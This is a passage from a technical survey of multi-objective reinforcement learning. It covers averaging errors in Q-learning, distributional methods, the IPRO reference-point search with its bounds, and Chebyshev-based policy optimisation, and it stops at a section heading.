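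Vamplew and colleagues call this kind of error value function interference. In their example, the agent maximises a different score, equal to twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One arm returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and both outcomes score 9. Their average, (7, −3, −3), scores only 5, so the agent prefers an arm that always returns (8, −3, −3), which scores 7. Averaging undervalues the risky arm under this score but would overvalue it under the Chebyshev function.

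Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of learning rate and initial exploration rate. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, the agent ended up with the wrong arm in all but one trial. Higher rates worked because they kept the estimate close to the latest return instead of the long-run average, but the researchers doubt that such high rates would work in more complex random problems.

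### Trips that never arrive

Under SER, the user cares about averages, so arm 1 is the right choice in the bandit. But the average covers every episode, including those that never reach the agent's current state.

Random rewards already require a change to the algorithm. *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) gives an example in which the agent first receives (1, 0) or (3, 0) with equal probability, then chooses among five actions. The user wants at least 4.4 on the first objective and, subject to that, as much as possible on the second, a rule called thresholded lexicographic ordering. An agent that tracks its actual accrued return chooses one action after (1, 0) and another after (3, 0), so it reaches 4.4 every time and averages (4.6, 5). Always taking the action worth (2.5, 6) would average (4.5,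 6), which the user would prefer.

The solution is to add up expected rewards instead of actual ones, so the agent always counts 2 on the first objective when it chooses an action. This agent learned the right action in 19 of 20 runs. In the other run, the first reward happened to average 1.891 during training, so the right action appeared to give 4.391, just below the threshold.

This solution fails when chance determines which state comes next. The same paper shows this with a problem called Space Traders, in which a ship must deliver goods from planet A to planet B and return with the payment. It can take one of three routes each way:

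| Journey | Route | Probability of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect | 1 | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 |
| Home | Indirect | 1 | 10 |
| Home | Direct | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Home | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 |

The user wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. Of the nine deterministic policies, the best is to fly out directly and home indirectly. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 units of time on average, since only 90% of trips include the journey home.

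Q-learning works backwards from the last decision:

1. At B, the agent rejects teleporting because its probability of success is only 0.85. The direct route has a probability of 0.9 and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses it.
2. At A, the agent now expects to fly home directly. Its overall probability of success is then 0.81 if it flies out directly and 0.765 if it teleports. Only the indirect route meets the threshold, with 0.9.

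The agent therefore flies out indirectly and home directly. The best policy dominates this one, which takes 19.9 units of time for the same 90% success rate.

The mistake is at B. If the ship flew out directly, 10% of such trips have already failed, so the journey home must succeed with probability at least 0.88/0.9, or about 0.978. If it flew out indirectly, 0.88 is enough. The accrued return does not reflect the earlier failures, because every ship that reaches B has a success reward of zero so far.

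The same thing can happen with the Chebyshev function. Take the ideal point (1, 0), a weight of 150 on success and a weight of 1 on time. The best policy is again to fly out directly and home indirectly, with a score of 15. But an agent that has reached B by the direct route compares these estimates:

| Route home | Estimate at B | Its score | True average for the whole policy | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
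| Indirect | (1, −15.5) | 15.5 | (0.9, −14.5) | **15** |
| Direct | (0.9, −13.4) | **15** | (0.81, −12.61) | 28.5 |

The agent chooses the direct route home. This makes flying out directly look bad, with a score of 28.5 at A, so the agent again flies out indirectly and home directly, for a score of 19.9.

*Probabilistic Planning Is Multi-Objective*, a 2007 report by Bryce and colleagues, had already described this problem in planning. In its example, chance leads to one of two branches, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the whole plan must succeed at least 60% of the time. The lowest-cost plan succeeds less than 60% of the time in the less likely branch because the other branch makes up for it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported the corresponding problem in learning algorithms.

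If the user accepts randomized policies, weighted sums can find two policies to mix. One teleports out and flies home indirectly, and the other takes the indirect route both ways. Choosing the first with probability 0.65 and the second with probability 0.35 gives a success rate of about 90% and an average time of 13.2, which is better than the best deterministic policy on both objectives.

### Attempts to repair Q-learning

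Kewen Ding and colleagues tested several remedies in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*. Every test used the 88% threshold and consisted of 20 runs of 20,000 episodes. The ordinary algorithm, which tracks expected rewards, learned the best policy in only one run. In 13 runs, it learned to fly out indirectly and home directly.

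One remedy is to change the rewards. Ding and colleagues gave a success reward of −1 whenever a trip failed, so the threshold became 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Flying out directly now has an expected success reward of −0.1, which the agent at B adds to the expected reward of each route home. The direct route home has an expected success reward of 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold. The indirect route gives a total of 0.9, so the agent correctly chooses it.

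However, this depends on when the penalty arrives. When Ding and colleagues added another state that delayed the failure on the direct route out, the accrued expected reward at B was zero again and the method never found the best policy. A designer would have to understand the problem very well to know which rewards would work.

Another remedy is an algorithm called MOSS, which keeps statistics about whole episodes. For each state, it estimates the probability $p$ of reaching that state, the average return $\mathbf{P}$ collected by then, and the average return $\mathbf{E}$ of episodes that never reach it. It then scores each action $a$ by

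$$\mathbf{U}(a) = p\,\big(\mathbf{P} + \mathbf{Q}(a)\big) + (1-p)\,\mathbf{E}$$

If the ship flies out directly, $p$ is 0.9 at B. The direct route home then has an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the indirect route has 0.9, so the agent makes the right choice.

MOSS failed when Ding and colleagues swapped the time costs of the two journeys, which made flying out indirectly and home directly the best policy. The ship always reaches B if it flies out indirectly, so $p$ should be 1. But MOSS also counts episodes in which the agent explored other routes. If these lower $p$ to 0.95, for example, the direct route home seems to succeed only 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time, and the agent rejects it. Gathering the statistics in a separate phase did not solve the problem.

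The most reliable approach was to choose a complete policy at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. The agent then compares only nine average returns and makes no local choices at B. This works for Space Traders, but a problem with 20 states and three actions in each would have about 3.5 billion policies.

The table shows how many runs ended with the best policy for each version of the problem. With a decaying learning rate, later returns influence the estimates less.

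| Method | Version | Decaying learning rate | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | Original | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | Original | 20 | 10 |
| Penalty for failure | Delayed failure | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | 20 | 15 |
| MOSS | Swapped time costs | 0 | 0 |
| Complete policies | Original | 20 | 14 |
| Complete policies | Swapped time costs | 19 | 13 |
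| Complete policies | Delayed failure | 20 | 10 |

The last three rows isolate the effect of noise, because an agent that chooses complete policies makes no local decisions. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, its estimates kept fluctuating with each new success or failure. In one run, a streak of successes pushed the estimate for taking the direct route both ways above the 88% threshold, although its true success rate is 81%. A decaying learning rate fixes most of this problem, but the ordinary algorithm then learned the same wrong policy in all 20 runs.

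Ding and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimates can cause arbitrarily large losses when the score is nonlinear. With a threshold, for example, a tiny error can make an unacceptable result look acceptable. The Chebyshev function is less sensitive to such errors. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value and the largest weight is $w_{\max}$, no score is wrong by more than $w_{\max}\varepsilon$. At that decision, the action the agent chooses therefore scores at most $2w_{\max}\varepsilon$ below the best one. The agent may still get a very different trade-off from the one it would have chosen with exact estimates, even though the two have similar scores.

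### Ties between different vectors

Averaging can cause errors even if the environment is fully deterministic, because the agent may add randomness of its own. Vamplew and colleagues show this with three states, using the same three-objective score as in their bandit. From state A, the agent can go to B or C:

| Next state | Action there | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (7, −1, −5) | **9** |
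| B | 2 | (7, −5, −1) | **9** |
| C | 1 | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| C | 2 | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

The agent should go to B, where both actions score 9. Q-learning usually breaks ties at random, so the estimate for going from A to B approaches the average, (7, −3, −3). This scores only 5, so the agent goes to C instead. With a single reward, tied actions have equal values, so averaging them doesn't change the value. Under a weighted sum, the average of tied vectors also has the same score as each vector.

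Under the Chebyshev function, a tie can make a state look better than it is. Suppose the agent can reach a state with tied returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or collect (0.4, 0.4) elsewhere. With the same utopia point and weights as in the bandit, the average of the tied returns, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.5, and the alternative scores 0.6. Lower scores are better, so the agent goes to the tied state, but either action there scores 1. This choice is wrong for a deterministic policy, though it would be right if the agent kept choosing between the tied actions at random and the user cared only about average returns.

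Averaging two vectors with the same Chebyshev score is harmless if the same objective is furthest behind in both, because the average then has that score too. The augmented function breaks many ties, but not the one between (1, 0) and (0, 1), because their shortfalls have the same sum.

Vamplew and colleagues repeated their sweep of learning and exploration rates on the three-state problem. With random tie-breaking, the agent went to C in most trials across much of the sweep, especially at intermediate learning rates. The estimate for B moves along the line between the two tied vectors, and B looks better than C only when the estimate is within about 15% of either end. A low learning rate can keep the estimate near one end, and a high one can make it jump between the ends, but intermediate rates often leave it in between.

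Breaking ties consistently instead of randomly prevents many wrong results. When the agent always chose the lower-numbered of two tied actions, it went to C in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. That rule also favours going to B in the first place, so Vamplew and colleagues tested the opposite rule as well. Always choosing the higher-numbered action still prevented 1,385 wrong results, so most of the improvement came from removing the randomness.

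But with some combinations of learning and exploration rates, every trial still failed. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the agent's preferred action at B keeps changing while its estimates settle, so the estimate at A mixes both returns. To test this, they lowered the first reward of action 2 at B. A reduction of 0.0001 was enough for the agent to learn the best policy in almost all trials, even with random tie-breaking. This supports their explanation, because the change makes action 1 preferable at B, so the agent can settle on it, but does not affect how B's best action compares with C's.

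Exact ties may therefore be easy to remove in a small table. Neural networks are a greater concern because their preferred actions can change very often during training. Vamplew and colleagues expect multi-objective networks to be particularly prone to interference, but their experiments used only tables.

### When every estimate is too high

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it updates its estimates using the action that looks best, and an action often looks best because its own estimate is too high. With a single reward, overestimating every action by the same amount does not change which one looks best. The same is true of a weighted sum. Under the Chebyshev function, adding $\delta$ to every objective changes each weighted shortfall by a different amount:

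$$w_i\,\big(z_i - (V_i + \delta)\big) = w_i\,(z_i - V_i) - w_i\,\delta$$

The objective with the largest weight improves the most, so the agent gives it too little priority. With equal weights, the ranking does not change as long as the estimates stay below the utopia point.

In the Deep Sea Treasure example from the previous section, with a weight of 0.85 on time, the treasure of 50 scores 11.9 and the treasure of 74 scores 14.45. If every estimate is 5 units too high on both objectives, these scores become 10.5 and 10.2, so the agent chooses the treasure of 74 instead. The error has the same effect as moving the utopia point from (0, 125) to (−5, 120).

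Vamplew and colleagues measured the effect on a variant of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto optimal policies, four of which a weighted sum can select. They treated each policy as a bandit arm and added errors to its true value vector. For each type of score, they drew 1,000 random settings of the weights or threshold, let the agent choose the arm that looked best, and compared its choice with the arm that was actually best. They also measured the loss in score as a fraction of the loss from choosing the worst arm.

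The experiments used errors of up to 5 units. When every estimate had the same error, the weighted sum led to no mistakes. The threshold rule led to many mistakes even with tiny errors, and almost every choice was wrong when the errors were large. The Chebyshev function was in between, and its mistakes were less severe than those of the threshold rule. In one example, with weights of 0.65 on treasure and 0.35 on time and an error of 2.5, the agent chose the policy next to the best one.

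The errors did more harm when they differed randomly between arms and objectives. The weighted sum then made mistakes too, but fewer than the Chebyshev function. For large errors, though, the Chebyshev function lost slightly less on the relative measure. This is consistent with the limit on losses from noise given above, and suggests that counting only wrong choices overstates the problem.

The experiment shows how sensitive each score is to a given error, but not how large the errors would be in practice, because Vamplew and colleagues added them by hand without training an agent. Using the same error for time and treasure is also somewhat arbitrary, because the two have different units.

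### Learning whole distributions

For ESR, the natural remedy is a distributional method, which learns how likely each possible return is, scores each return separately and then averages the scores, instead of averaging the returns first. For arm 1 of the first bandit, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent correctly chooses arm 2. The method also solves the problem with ties, because if every return scores 1, the average score is also 1.

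The agent needs the joint distribution of all objectives, because two arms can have the same distribution for each objective but different average Chebyshev scores. Suppose another arm returns (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. Each objective is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, as with arm 1, but the average Chebyshev score is 0.5 instead of 1.

*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues) turns this idea into an algorithm called MO-CDQN. A fixed grid of vectors covers the range of possible returns, and a neural network estimates the probability of each vector for every action. To choose an action, the agent adds its accrued return to every vector in the grid, scores each sum and averages the scores, weighted by probability. After each step, it multiplies the returns in the next state's distribution by the discount factor, adds the reward just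 received and moves the probabilities to the nearest grid points. It then trains the network towards the resulting distribution.

One test of MO-CDQN offers a choice between a guaranteed (3, 3) and a gamble that gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, scored by the product of the two objectives. The gamble's average is (5, 5), with a product of 25, but each outcome has a product of 0. (The paper's text and diagram give different rewards for the preceding step, but the guaranteed option is better with either.) MO-CDQN learned probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for the gamble's outcomes and solved the problem, while an earlier version of Q-learning for this kind of score did not.

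Chouaki and colleagues also compared MO-CDQN with two methods that learn a policy directly, EUPG and MOCAC. One of their scores was the smaller of two objectives, which is an achievement function with a reference point of zero and equal weights. On the Fruit Tree Navigation task, the best MO-CDQN policy scored 0.479, against 0.471 for EUPG and 0.285 for MOCAC, with half as many training steps. But these are the best results from five runs, so the small lead over EUPG may be luck. The task is also deterministic, so only the small gamble tests whether the method handles random outcomes correctly.

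The main drawback is the size of the grid. With 50 values per objective, the grid holds 2,500 probabilities for each action with two objectives, 125,000 with three and more than 15 billion with six. Fruit Tree Navigation has six objectives, and Chouaki and colleagues used at most three of them.

Rewarding each action with the change it makes to the score, as described in the previous section, also avoids the averaging problem under ESR. The agent learns only one number per action, so it needs no grid. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that this might also reduce the sensitivity to overestimation. But the learned values apply to only one set of weights. If the weights change, an agent that has learned a distribution of vectors can compute new scores from it, although it may need more training to find the best policy.

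Neither approach solves Space Traders under SER. Ding and colleagues suggest that distributions might help, but even a perfect distribution of the returns from B would omit the ships that never reached B.

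## Finding the whole front by moving the reference point

A fine grid of Chebyshev weights can find all ten treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, but it takes many training runs and would not rule out an eleventh. Röpke and colleagues proposed Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), posted in 2024 and presented at a conference in 2025, which keeps the weights fixed and moves the reference point of an achievement function. Each result rules out some of the remaining possibilities, and IPRO places the next reference point where an undiscovered policy could still be.

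IPRO works for any class of policies, but its main purpose is to find deterministic policies with memory. Röpke and colleagues knew of no earlier method that could learn non-convex fronts of such policies in general environments.

### Ruling out regions

If a policy is Pareto optimal, no other policy can be better on every objective, so all value vectors strictly above its own are infeasible. The search can also ignore all value vectors below the policy's own, because they are dominated. If a search fails because no policy is strictly better than the reference point on every objective, everything strictly above that point is infeasible too.

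IPRO uses these facts as follows:

1. It maximises each objective separately. This gives the ideal point and the first few members of the front. The exact nadir is hard to compute, so it minimises each objective separately to get a point at or below the nadir. The two points are opposite corners of a box that contains the whole front.
2. It marks the dominated and infeasible regions of the box and lists the corners of the unexplored space between them. Any undiscovered Pareto optimal result lies above some lower corner and below some upper corner.
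3. It picks a lower corner as the reference point and runs a solver to find a policy that is strictly better on every objective.
4. If the solver succeeds, IPRO adds the policy to the front, and both regions grow. If the solver fails, IPRO marks everything above the corner as infeasible.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until every upper corner is within a chosen tolerance $\tau$ of some result it has found.

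With two objectives, the unexplored space is a row of separate rectangles, and IPRO starts with the largest. With more objectives, the regions can overlap, so IPRO picks the corner that could add the most hypervolume.

### Six queries in Deep Sea Treasure

Suppose IPRO has already found the nearest treasure, (−1, 1), and the farthest, (−19, 124). The unexplored rectangle has its lower corner at (−19, 1) and its upper corner at (−1, 124). The solver divides the time surplus over the reference point by 18 and the treasure surplus by 123, then maximises the smaller of the two results.

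From (−19, 1), the treasure of 50 scores highest, at min(5/18, 49/123) = 0.278. The next best is the treasure of 24, at 0.187, so the solver returns (−14, 50). This leaves two rectangles to search, one for shorter trips with area 13 × 49 = 637 and one for longer trips with area 5 × 74 = 370. The second query starts from the lower corner of the larger rectangle, (−14, 1).

The last two columns of the table show how far an undiscovered treasure could be from the results found so far, and how far one actually is. The distance from an undiscovered treasure to a found result is the larger of the treasure's advantages over that result on the two objectives. The treasure's distance from the found results as a whole is the smallest of these distances.

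| Query | Reference point | Result | Guaranteed limit on the shortfall | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 18 | 10 |
| 1 | (−19, 1) | (−14, 50) | 13 | 6 |
| 2 | (−14, 1) | (−9, 16) | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | (−19, 50) | (−17, 74) | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | (−14, 16) | (−13, 24) | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | (−9, 1) | (−8, 8) | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | (−19, 74) | none | 7 | 2 |

The fourth query finds the treasure of 24, which a grid of eleven Chebyshev weights missed with or without rescaling. The sixth query fails because no trip of 18 steps or fewer collects more than 74 units, so its rectangle needs no further search.

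Finding the other eight treasures takes eight successful queries. Another nine queries fail, one for each gap between neighbouring treasures, which brings the total to 17. If the solver was right every time, the user then knows that there is no eleventh treasure.

### Error and iteration bounds

The guaranteed limit in the table comes from the upper corners. Let $V_t$ be the set of results found after $t$ queries and $U_t$ the set of upper corners. Every undiscovered Pareto optimal result $\mathbf{v}^*$ lies at or below some corner $\mathbf{u}$, so

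$$\min_{\mathbf{v} \in V_t} \max_i \,(v^*_i - v_i) \;\le\; \max_{\mathbf{u} \in U_t} \min_{\mathbf{v} \in V_t} \max_i \,(u_i - v_i)$$

The right-hand side never increases, and the user can calculate it after every query without knowing the front.

Röpke and colleagues state this theorem with the ordinary maximum distance $\max_i |v^*_i - v_i|$, which also counts objectives where the found result is better. In that form, the theorem fails in Deep Sea Treasure. At the start, the treasure of 74 is 50 away from the nearest found result, (−19, 124), but the bound is 18. The bound is correct if only shortfalls count, which is also how they describe the errors in their experiments.

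For any $\tau$ above zero, IPRO finishes after finitely many queries if the solver always meets its specification. Let $k_j$ be the length of the box on objective $j$ divided by $\tau$, rounded up. With $d$ objectives, the number of queries is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j - 1)$$

To see why, divide the box into cubes with sides of length $\tau$. In the worst case, the front occupies as many cubes as possible without any cube being strictly better than another. That number equals the number of cubes along the upper faces of the box, which is the total minus a box that is one cube shorter in each direction. If the tolerance is a tenth of the range of every objective, each $k_j$ is 10:

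| Objectives | Maximum number of queries |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 271 |
| 4 | 3,439 |
| 9 | 612,579,511 |

With $\tau = 0$, IPRO converges to the exact front only in the limit, and only under further assumptions. Röpke's doctoral dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), replaces some of the original assumptions with the requirements that IPRO eventually returns to every region that still matters and that each query there has some chance of making substantial progress.

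He also shows that the error bound can stay large when the real error is almost zero. Suppose IPRO has found (10, 0) and (0, 10), the only undiscovered Pareto optimal result is (5, 5), and all other attainable results have the form (5, $y$) with $y$ below 5. A solver that guarantees only weak Pareto optimality might return (5, 3), then (5, 4), then (5, 4.5), and so on. These results approach (5, 5), but the upper corner (5, 10) remains, so the bound stays at 5 and IPRO would never stop if the user had set a tolerance below 5.

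### Pareto oracles

Röpke and colleagues call the solver a Pareto oracle, and its guarantee depends on the achievement function it maximises. They use the augmented Chebyshev function in the achievement form given earlier, but apply the weights to both the sum and the minimum. Each weight $\lambda_j$ is 1 divided by the box's length along objective $j$, which puts the objectives on a common scale.

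With $\rho = 0$, the score reliably shows whether a query succeeded, but the solver may return a route with wasted steps. For example, if the second query returns (−11, 16), IPRO needs an extra query at the new corner (−11, 1) to find the direct route to the treasure of 16.

With $\rho$ above zero, the result is always Pareto optimal but may lie outside the target region. If $\rho = 0.4$ in the fourth query, the treasures of 16 and 50 both score about 0.111, and the treasure of 24 scores 0.104. So the solver returns a treasure IPRO already has, and IPRO closes the rectangle that contains the treasure of 24.

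The theoretical remedy is to raise the reference point by the tolerance $\tau$ on every objective before scoring. If $\tau$ is large enough, every result with a score of zero or more lies in the target region. However, the method can then miss results that are better than the corner by less than $\tau$ on some objective.

Röpke's implementation leaves the shift out because, he writes, the smallest safe shift is often impractical to determine. He says extra bookkeeping can handle results outside the target region and the omission does not affect performance in practice. However, it can leave little margin in the choice of $\rho$. With the box from the published Deep Sea Treasure experiments (49 steps by 124 units of treasure), the fourth query would miss the treasure of 24 for any $\rho$ above about 0.108. DQN and PPO, two of the learning algorithms in those experiments, used 0.1.

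Another kind of oracle avoids $\rho$. It maximises the sum of the objectives, subject to each one being at least $\tau$ above the reference point. Any policy that dominated the one it returns would also meet these constraints and have a higher sum, so the returned policy must be Pareto optimal. For deterministic policies with memory, however, finding a Pareto optimal policy above a given reference point is NP-hard, so Röpke and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise the achievement function.

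### Training the solver

Röpke and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms. One is DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. They combined it with the augmented state described earlier, so it also uses the actual accrued return, whereas SER requires an average over episodes.

The other two, A2C and PPO, are policy-gradient methods. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ gives the probability of each action, and training changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. If the goal is a nonlinear function $f$ of the expected return, the chain rule gives the direction:

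$$\nabla_\theta f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial V_i}(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \; \nabla_\theta V_i^{\pi}$$

Each $\nabla_\theta V_i^{\pi}$ is the ordinary policy gradient for one objective, so the update is the same as for a weighted sum with weights $\partial f / \partial V_i$, except that the weights change as the policy changes. For the augmented Chebyshev function, the weight is $(1+\rho)\lambda_i$ on the objective with the lowest scaled surplus and $\rho\lambda_i$ on every other objective.

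Suppose the reference point is (−14, 16), $\rho$ is 0.1, and the policy averages (−13, 20). With the scales from the worked example, treasure has the lower scaled surplus, so the weights are 1.1/123 = 0.0089 on treasure and 0.1/18 = 0.0056 on time. If the average treasure rises to 24, time has the lower scaled surplus, so the weight on time rises to 0.061 and the weight on treasure drops to 0.0008.

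This method applies $f$ to the policy's average return over all episodes, including those that end early, so it avoids the mistake that Q-learning makes in Space Traders. But it trains a randomized policy, and the user wants a deterministic one. So Röpke and colleagues take the most probable action in each state when they evaluate the policy, which can change its results.

The function used for training can favour a randomized policy. In the first Deep Sea Treasure query, the best randomized policy chooses between the nearest and farthest treasures with equal probability and scores 0.5, while the treasure of 50 scores only 0.278. If training found that policy, taking its most probable action would lead to one of the two end points, which scores 0, and the query would fail. The method therefore depends on training ending close to a deterministic policy. Röpke and colleagues observed that it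 typically did, and they cite theoretical work that guarantees the best deterministic policy under some assumptions.

Training a new network for every query would be wasteful, so the networks also take the reference point as an input and are reused from one query to the next. In most of the experiments, they were first trained on randomly chosen reference points.

### Results on three tasks

Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with three other methods, running each five times. GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning rely on weighted sums. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) train one network to choose actions that lead to a requested return, and were designed for deterministic environments. All the methods could keep every non-dominated policy found in an evaluation, even if later training lost it.

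Besides Deep Sea Treasure, the tasks were Minecart and MO-Reacher. In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, and some outcomes are random. In MO-Reacher, the agent tries to stay close to four balls arranged in a circle. The table gives the average shift needed to reach any undiscovered Pareto-optimal result, so lower values are better.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
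|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | **0.0** | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | **2.84** |
| IPRO with DQN | **0.0** | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | **0.0** | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | **0.42** | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | **0.42** | 11.41 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, IPRO found the whole front in every run with PPO and DQN. PCN did too, and usually needed fewer training steps because it learns many policies at once. The two end points alone would give a shortfall of 10, so GPI-LS must have found other treasures during training. A weighted sum cannot select these treasures, but an agent may pass through policies that reach them before it converges.

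The other two tasks are weak tests of how methods handle non-convex fronts, because Minecart's designers intended its front to be convex and MO-Reacher's is mostly convex. As one would expect, the weighted-sum methods had the smallest errors on Minecart. Röpke and colleagues also drew random nonlinear utility functions and measured how much the worst-served user would lose by choosing from the policies found. On this measure, IPRO with A2C or PPO beat all the other methods on Minecart.

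DQN was the weakest of the three solvers on both larger tasks. Using the actual accrued return instead of its average may have hurt it on Minecart, but MO-Reacher is deterministic, so that cannot explain its poor result there. Röpke and colleagues suspect their improvised adaptation of DQN.

The comparison leaves out some of the training IPRO needs. Röpke and colleagues supplied the corners of the box in advance, reasoning that ordinary single-objective learning could find them, and their learning curves omit the practice phase. The true fronts of the larger tasks are also unknown, so the errors are relative to the best policies any of the methods found.

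### When the solver is wrong

The proofs assume that the solver always meets its specification, but a neural network may miss an existing policy or return a suboptimal one. IPRO can repair such a mistake if a later answer contradicts it. Suppose the first query in Deep Sea Treasure returns (−17, 16), a trip to the treasure of 16 with eight wasted steps. IPRO marks everything strictly better as infeasible and queries (−17, 1) next. The solver returns (−13, 24), which is better than (−17, 16) on both objectives, so the first answer must have been suboptimal.

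IPRO then backtracks. It replays its history up to the mistake, replaces the wrong answer with (−13, 24), and goes through the later queries again. It reuses their results wherever they still apply, so it does not have to repeat all the training.

A mistake remains if no later answer contradicts it. In the worst case, the solver would falsely report failure on the first query, and IPRO would mark the whole rectangle as infeasible. It would then stop with two treasures and an error bound of zero, although the treasure of 16 is 10 steps quicker than one of them and worth 15 more than the other. The bound is only as reliable as the solver, and training does not prove that a failed query had no solution.

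The finite iteration bound is not informative for the published experiments either. They used $\tau = 0$ for Deep Sea Treasure, which gives no finite bound, and $\tau = 10^{-15}$ for the other tasks, which gives a bound of about $3 \times 10^{51}$ queries for MO-Reacher. The experiments show that the search can work well with learned solvers, but the theorems do not explain why.

### User guidance and constraint-based search

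IPRO fits the theory better when an ordinary search algorithm can serve as the solver. Speziali, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning*, use it to plan walking routes for people with limited mobility. The user looks at a route and says which objective should improve. The algorithm then queries a corner that guarantees an improvement in that objective, and a depth-first search looks for a suitable route. This returns to Wierzbicki's original use of reference points, except that the user does not have to name any levels.

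On a real map of part of Amsterdam, the seven Pareto optimal routes ranged from 568 metres with eight crossings to 1,335 metres with two. Finding one route took 4.7 seconds on average, while computing all seven in advance took 70 seconds. Simulated users also found good routes after fewer questions than with a method that needs the whole front first. This matters because people interviewed for the project were willing to answer only a few questions, but Speziali and colleagues have yet to test the algorithm with real users. The seven routes form a convex front, so weighted sums could have found them all.

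Another way to fill in a front is to constrain some objectives while improving another. C-MORL, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, first trains a few policies on weighted sums. It then picks the policies with the widest gaps around them and improves one objective at a time, while keeping the others above a fraction $\beta$ of their current values, such as 0.9. (As written, this rule suits only positive returns. For a time of −14, it would demand at least −12.6, which the current policy does not achieve.)

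For a fixed number of policies and improvement steps, C-MORL's running time grows only linearly with the number of objectives. It had the highest hypervolume on all ten benchmarks, including a building-heating task with nine objectives on which three of the other methods exceeded the 100-hour limit. Unlike IPRO, it gives no bound on what it has missed, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the two. C-MORL's constraints can lead to policies in a non-convex part of the front, but no user would receive one of these policies, because C-MORL gives each user the policy with the highest weighted sum.

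## Training policies on the Chebyshev objective directly (2024 to 2026)

IPRO trains its policies by following the gradient of an achievement function. Under the plain Chebyshev function, only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall contributes to this gradient, so the gradient can jump when a small change in the policy makes another objective's shortfall the largest.

A bandit from an earlier section shows the problem. One arm is worth (0.2, 0.8), the other is worth (0.8, 0.2), and the agent pulls the second with probability $p$. With a utopia point just above (0.8, 0.8) and equal weights, the score is about $\max(0.3(1-p),\, 0.3p)$, which is lowest at $p = 1/2$. The slope is −0.3 below this point and 0.3 above it, so its size doesn't shrink as the agent gets close. With a step size of 0.1, an agent at $p = 0.49$ moves to 0.52, then back to 0.49, and keeps alternating between the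 two.

Neural networks also have a problem that *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* calls gradient starvation. While one objective is the worst, the others provide almost no training signal, and the network may lose what it had learned about them.

### Three updates instead of a maximum

Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem so that the maximum disappears. The largest of several numbers is also their largest possible weighted average, because the average can put all its weight on the largest number. Let $q_i$ be these averaging weights, which add up to 1 and are separate from the user's weights $w_i$. The utopia point also depends on the best value of each objective, which the agent doesn't know, so an auxiliary policy $\nu_i$ searches for each one. The problem becomes

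$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\mathbf{q}} \; \max_{\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n} \; \sum_i q_i \, w_i \left(V_i^{\nu_i} + \iota - V_i^{\pi}\right)$$

where $\iota$ is the small gap between the ideal and utopia points. If $\mathbf{q}$ and the auxiliary policies are fixed, finding the best $\pi$ is an ordinary single-reward problem with weights $q_i w_i$.

The algorithm, TchRL, makes three updates in each round:

1. It multiplies each $q_i$ by $e^{\eta d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the current estimate of the weighted shortfall on objective $i$ and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the $q_i$ to add up to 1, so objectives that are further behind gain weight.
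2. For each objective, it finds the auxiliary policy that looks best on that objective alone.
3. It finds the main policy with the highest weighted sum under the weights $q_i w_i$.

The agent then runs each of these policies for one episode and uses the results to improve its estimates of the rewards and transitions. The estimates include a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, which encourages exploration. The bonus halves when the number of tries quadruples.

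Suppose the agent already knows the two arms, the user's weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and $\eta = 1$. The main policy pulls the second arm whenever $q_1$ is more than half of $q_2$. Each pull of the first arm leaves a weighted shortfall of 0.4 on reward 1, and each pull of the second leaves 0.2 on reward 2. Starting from equal $q_i$, the agent pulls the second arm four times, then repeats a cycle of one pull of the first arm and two of the second. The cycle averages (0.6, 0.4), the trade-off these weights should select.

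No single round produces this trade-off, so the algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all the rounds. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of them at random and follows it to the end.

### How much experience it takes

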